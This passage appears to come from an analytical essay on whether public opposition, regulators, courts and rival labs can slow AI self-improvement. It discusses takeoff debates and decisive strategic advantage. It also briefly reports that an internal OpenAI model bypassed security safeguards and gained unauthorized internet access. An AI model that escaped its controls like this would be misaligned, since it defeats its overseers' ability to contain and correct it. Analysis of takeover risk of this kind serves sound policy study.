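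Growth in new capacity slowed sharply, from sixfold to 2.5-fold. But the slowdown began after 2023, before most of the cancellations. Opponents stopped only six projects in 2024, and 21 of the 25 cancellations in 2025 came in the second half, according to Gutierrez. Epoch AI describes 2023 as an exceptional surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by a new Nvidia chip. The slower growth in total capacity follows almost automatically, because if yearly additions grow 2.5-fold each year, the total eventually grows at the same rate.

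Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull while buyers wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nobody has shown that opposition caused any of it. Opposition could still have an effect later, because a project refused at the planning stage would probably have taken a year or more to start housing chips, and You's estimates count chips when companies sell them, not when they start running.

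Even a general shortage of computing power might not affect frontier research for some time. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent. The rest goes to uses such as recommending posts on social media and running smaller companies' models. A rich laboratory can outbid those users, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent a data centre, Colossus 1, from its rival xAI. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's, and each cancelled data centre would affect them much more directly.

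For now, AI companies are buying computing power as fast as ever. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Opposition may be making computing power more expensive, but heavy buying by Anthropic and OpenAI is a simpler explanation for the roughly 30 percent rise in hourly chip rental prices in early 2026.

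### Government and court action

Governments can also reduce the revenue that pays for research by restricting what AI companies sell. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

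The investigation does not limit AI research done by AI. The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which mainly concerns how companies treat their customers. The investigation could still affect this research indirectly, since Anthropic has warned that the probe may bring significant costs and change how its models are designed. A fine alone would hardly leave the company short of money for research, because its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

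The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Donald Trump on September 29, 2026, relates more directly to the research itself. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

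Auditors could matter a great deal, because outsiders otherwise learn about automated research late and only from what companies choose to publish. But requiring companies to hire an auditor does not limit how much research AI systems do or how quickly one model helps build the next. Whether the accord slows self-improvement will depend on what the January standards require and whether anyone enforces them.

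On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit restricts nothing so far. A win could directly stop recursive self-improvement at these companies, depending on the wording of the order. A ban on training larger models, for example, might still let a company use its existing ones to search for better algorithms.

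### How long reactions take

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow legislation can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Unless legislators postpone them again, the first of these duties will start more than six and a half years after the proposal. Even then, they would do little to slow AI research, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market.

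The White House accord was much quicker, setting a deadline for hiring auditors 93 days after the signing. If new computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow by about a quarter in 93 days and more than 400-fold in the time the AI Act will have taken. Both periods start with a political decision rather than the AI advance that prompted it, so the full response times are longer.

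The accord was quick partly because it is voluntary. Local governments have also acted quickly, and their decisions are binding. Gutierrez describes how the town board of Peculiar, Missouri, voted unanimously to approve the rezoning for a data centre in April 2024, then voted unanimously six months later to remove data centres from its zoning code. The reversal took longer in Warrenton, Virginia. The council approved an Amazon data centre in February 2023, and all four members who had voted for it lost their seats in the November 2024 election. The new council then reversed the decision.

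These cases show that governments can reverse themselves in either direction. The delay to the AI Act is more relevant to self-improvement because it came as AI was taking over more of the research. The first postponement lasts 16 months, about three times as long as Anthropic's AI systems took to go from doing 1 percent of the company's research with little supervision to doing 26 percent.

### Slow adoption and fast research

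Some researchers expect society to slow AI even without new laws. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and their staff's work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and people's adoption of those products. They expect organizations, habits and safety rules to slow adoption more than the other two.

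Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction in his 2026 essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*. He expects models to improve faster as AI helps to build them, but doubts that the wider economy will take off within this decade, because new systems still have to get through court cases, compliance, old software and political resistance. Companies may find ways round some of these obstacles, but that also takes time. His example is India's pharmaceutical industry, which invented much cheaper ways of making drugs in the 1990s but still needed years of trials and regulatory work before it changed the market.

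Krier considers the objection that a laboratory can use its models for its own research as soon as they are ready, whether or not anyone else adopts them. He calls it overstated because he thinks the bottlenecks are "structural, not incidental". Most of the obstacles he lists stand between a finished model and its users, but two apply inside a laboratory. People are still needed for some of the work, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and companies have to justify the cost of training over time, mainly by selling what they build.

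The evidence from Anthropic favours the reply so far. METR estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast during the same year in which cancellations, subpoenas and ballot defeats multiplied. This shows that a laboratory can speed up while much of the public is turning against the industry, although progress might have been faster still without the opposition.

Money could become a constraint sooner than the reply implies. Krier quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he could not buy $1 trillion of computing power a year in 2027, even if he thought revenue might keep growing tenfold, because the company would go bankrupt if that growth came a year late. A regulator that delayed sales by a year could therefore seriously damage a laboratory that had already committed to such purchases, and the risk of a delay gives a cautious laboratory reason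 to order fewer chips.

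## Rival laboratories: closing the gap or speeding the race

When one laboratory pulls ahead, its rivals have strong reasons to catch up, and they can respond much faster than a legislature. Catching up shrinks the leader's advantage without slowing the leader. If three companies match the leader's new pace, AI as a whole improves faster than if one company sped up alone. Competition would slow self-improvement only if it slowed the whole field, for instance by driving up the price of chips. It could also speed the field up by pushing each company to skip precautions.

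### Whether one project can pull away

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson imagined UberTool, a company whose tools improve one another and which keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use each tool to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

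Hanson also argued that the winner's margin grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms buy inputs from one another or own parts of one another. The winners' margins were smaller in farming and industry than at the origin of life, he argued, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Some of these conditions hold among AI companies today. When xAI rents a data centre to Anthropic, for example, it earns money from its rival's growth.

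Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought recursivity and the advantage that earlier wins give in later rounds explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and that he saw no greater cumulative advantage in AI than in human teams of toolmakers. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, mostly thanks to AI, suggests that recursivity is real, but it doesn't show that the gains stay with one company, the point Hanson disputed.

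The extreme outcome is what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project to dominate all others. He argued that a fast takeoff makes this more likely, because if the leader needs only days or weeks to complete its takeoff and the runner-up is months behind, the leader will finish before the runner-up starts. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

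Hanson expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers this less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. The essay says Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build than the technology itself. He expected that with many developers competing to make AI useful, somebody would build and sell the slightly worse version first, so nobody would get far ahead.

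Christiano's slow takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubled in a single year. He also expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and people are already alarmed. If so, society would have time to react before the most powerful systems existed.

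In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that similar technology need not have similar effects. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 percent of humanity's impact. Similarly, an almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but it could not have run a power station. He also thought regulation would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when approval takes most of the time. On this view, social obstacles delay AI's visible effects but not its development, so the public loses the warning that Christiano counted on. Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would help much, citing Covid, which frightened people but did not make governments rush to build more vaccine factories.

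The record so far partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Public alarm arrived early, as Christiano predicted, and voters and regulators acted on it in 2025 and 2026. But world output is growing far more slowly than 19 percent a year, and AI has moved into AI research much faster than into most of the economy, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

### Leads in a faster world

A project might gain a decisive lead even if progress is continuous and many projects share in it. Kokotajlo (2019), then writing for the research group AI Impacts, put the chance of this at 30 percent or more in a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish its innovations and can use its own secrets plus everything public. The leader therefore only has to accumulate secrets faster than the runner-up, rather than out-innovate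 the rest of the world combined.

How quickly that gap widens depends on how many innovations are public. Suppose the leader makes 11 secret innovations a month and the runner-up makes 10. If each can use only its own, the runner-up is about a month behind after a year. If both can also use 90 public innovations a month, it is less than four days behind. Kokotajlo expected the gap to grow faster than this once innovations start to speed up further innovation.

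He then argued that a great power 30 years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. In a follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he conjectured more generally that the lead needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. He added that a faction with such an advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it.

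An example with invented numbers shows how a change in the pace of progress affects a lead. The leader starts three months ahead of its only rival, measured in months of work at the old pace.

| Position after six months | Leader | Rival | Lead in months of old progress | Lead on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 15 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 months |
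| The rival also doubles its pace, after three months | 15 | 9 | 6 | 3 months |

The calendar lead is how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. If the rival copies the speed-up after its usual delay of three months, it stays three months behind, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time. A steady gap between the release dates of rival models can therefore hide a growing gap in ability. The leader reaches 15 whether or not the rival responds. The response narrows the lead by a third, but it does so by making the rival faster, without slowing the leader.

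### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest followers to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3, it was still the best open-weight model overall but was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

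The lag shows no clear trend across Raschka's earlier cases. Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in early 2025 and Kimi K3 by 95 days in 2026. If the leaders have sped up over that time, a roughly constant lag means the followers have too.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, or eight points on its capabilities index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test questions are public but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better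 guide.

By Kokotajlo's figures, whether lags like these give the leader a decisive advantage depends on how fast progress has become. At 10 times the industrial pace, a project would need to be three years ahead, far longer than any of these lags. At 100 times the pace, it would need a lead of just under four months, so three months would fall slightly short and six to ten months would be more than enough. However, his threshold is a guess based on military history. The lags also compare only public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

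The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, seem closer to each other than to the open-weight developers. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP one after the other on November 23. That problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

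Matching results on two famous problems make a long secret lead in mathematics unlikely. They are weaker evidence about AI research, where a company can gain an advantage from better data, more chips or unpublished training methods without it showing in mathematical results. A company that already has a result also has a reason to publish it as soon as a rival publishes the same one, so the release dates can be closer together than the discoveries were.

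### What laboratories keep to themselves

Hanson's argument relies on technology leaking to rivals. Kokotajlo bases his on secrecy, because he considers an AI project much less leaky than a whole economy. He acknowledges that Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. But he notes that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb.

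AI companies guard information that would help a competitor, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's report. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. If Anthropic is right that the redacted evidence would speed up rivals, keeping it secret probably slows the field somewhat while preserving the company's lead. Publishing it would do the reverse, because whatever helps rivals catch up also tends to speed up the race.

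Secrecy has limits because products reveal a good deal. Anthropic's chief executive concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Competition and restraint

Rivalry can also lead a company to abandon limits it had set for itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that month that stopping would not really help anyone, and that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. He was predicting how other companies would behave, and he may be right. But if every laboratory reasons this way, none will stop, even if all would prefer a slower race.

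The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement on November 18 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

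Twelve days later Anthropic slowed down anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pre-training its next model until at least January. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Both companies acknowledged that such delays hurt their competitive position. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. A company that paused only its releases would lose revenue but could still use its models in its own research.

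Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out 84 days apart. If research stopped completely during the wait, adding 14 days to a cycle of that length would cut the pace by a seventh. The real effect is smaller because research can continue with the previous model. But a fixed wait slows progress more as cycles get shorter, and with a 42-day cycle it could cut the pace by up to a quarter.

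Amodei thinks competition can also spread restraint. He says that recruits who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and the White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But Amodei also warned in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

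A joint slowdown would answer Kaplan's objection, since no company would have to stop alone, but it could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down already amounted to an illegal agreement. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to exchange safety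 information, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models, which is what would slow the field, is legally riskier.

American companies could slow down together only while their lead over China lasted. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

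In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). An incident channel could make a crisis less likely without affecting how fast either country's laboratories work.

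GovAI recommends agreements that let countries pace progress without fear of falling behind, and verification tools developed before anyone needs them. It also warns that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A state that expected to lose the race might try to stop the leader by force, which, unlike catching up, would slow the whole field.
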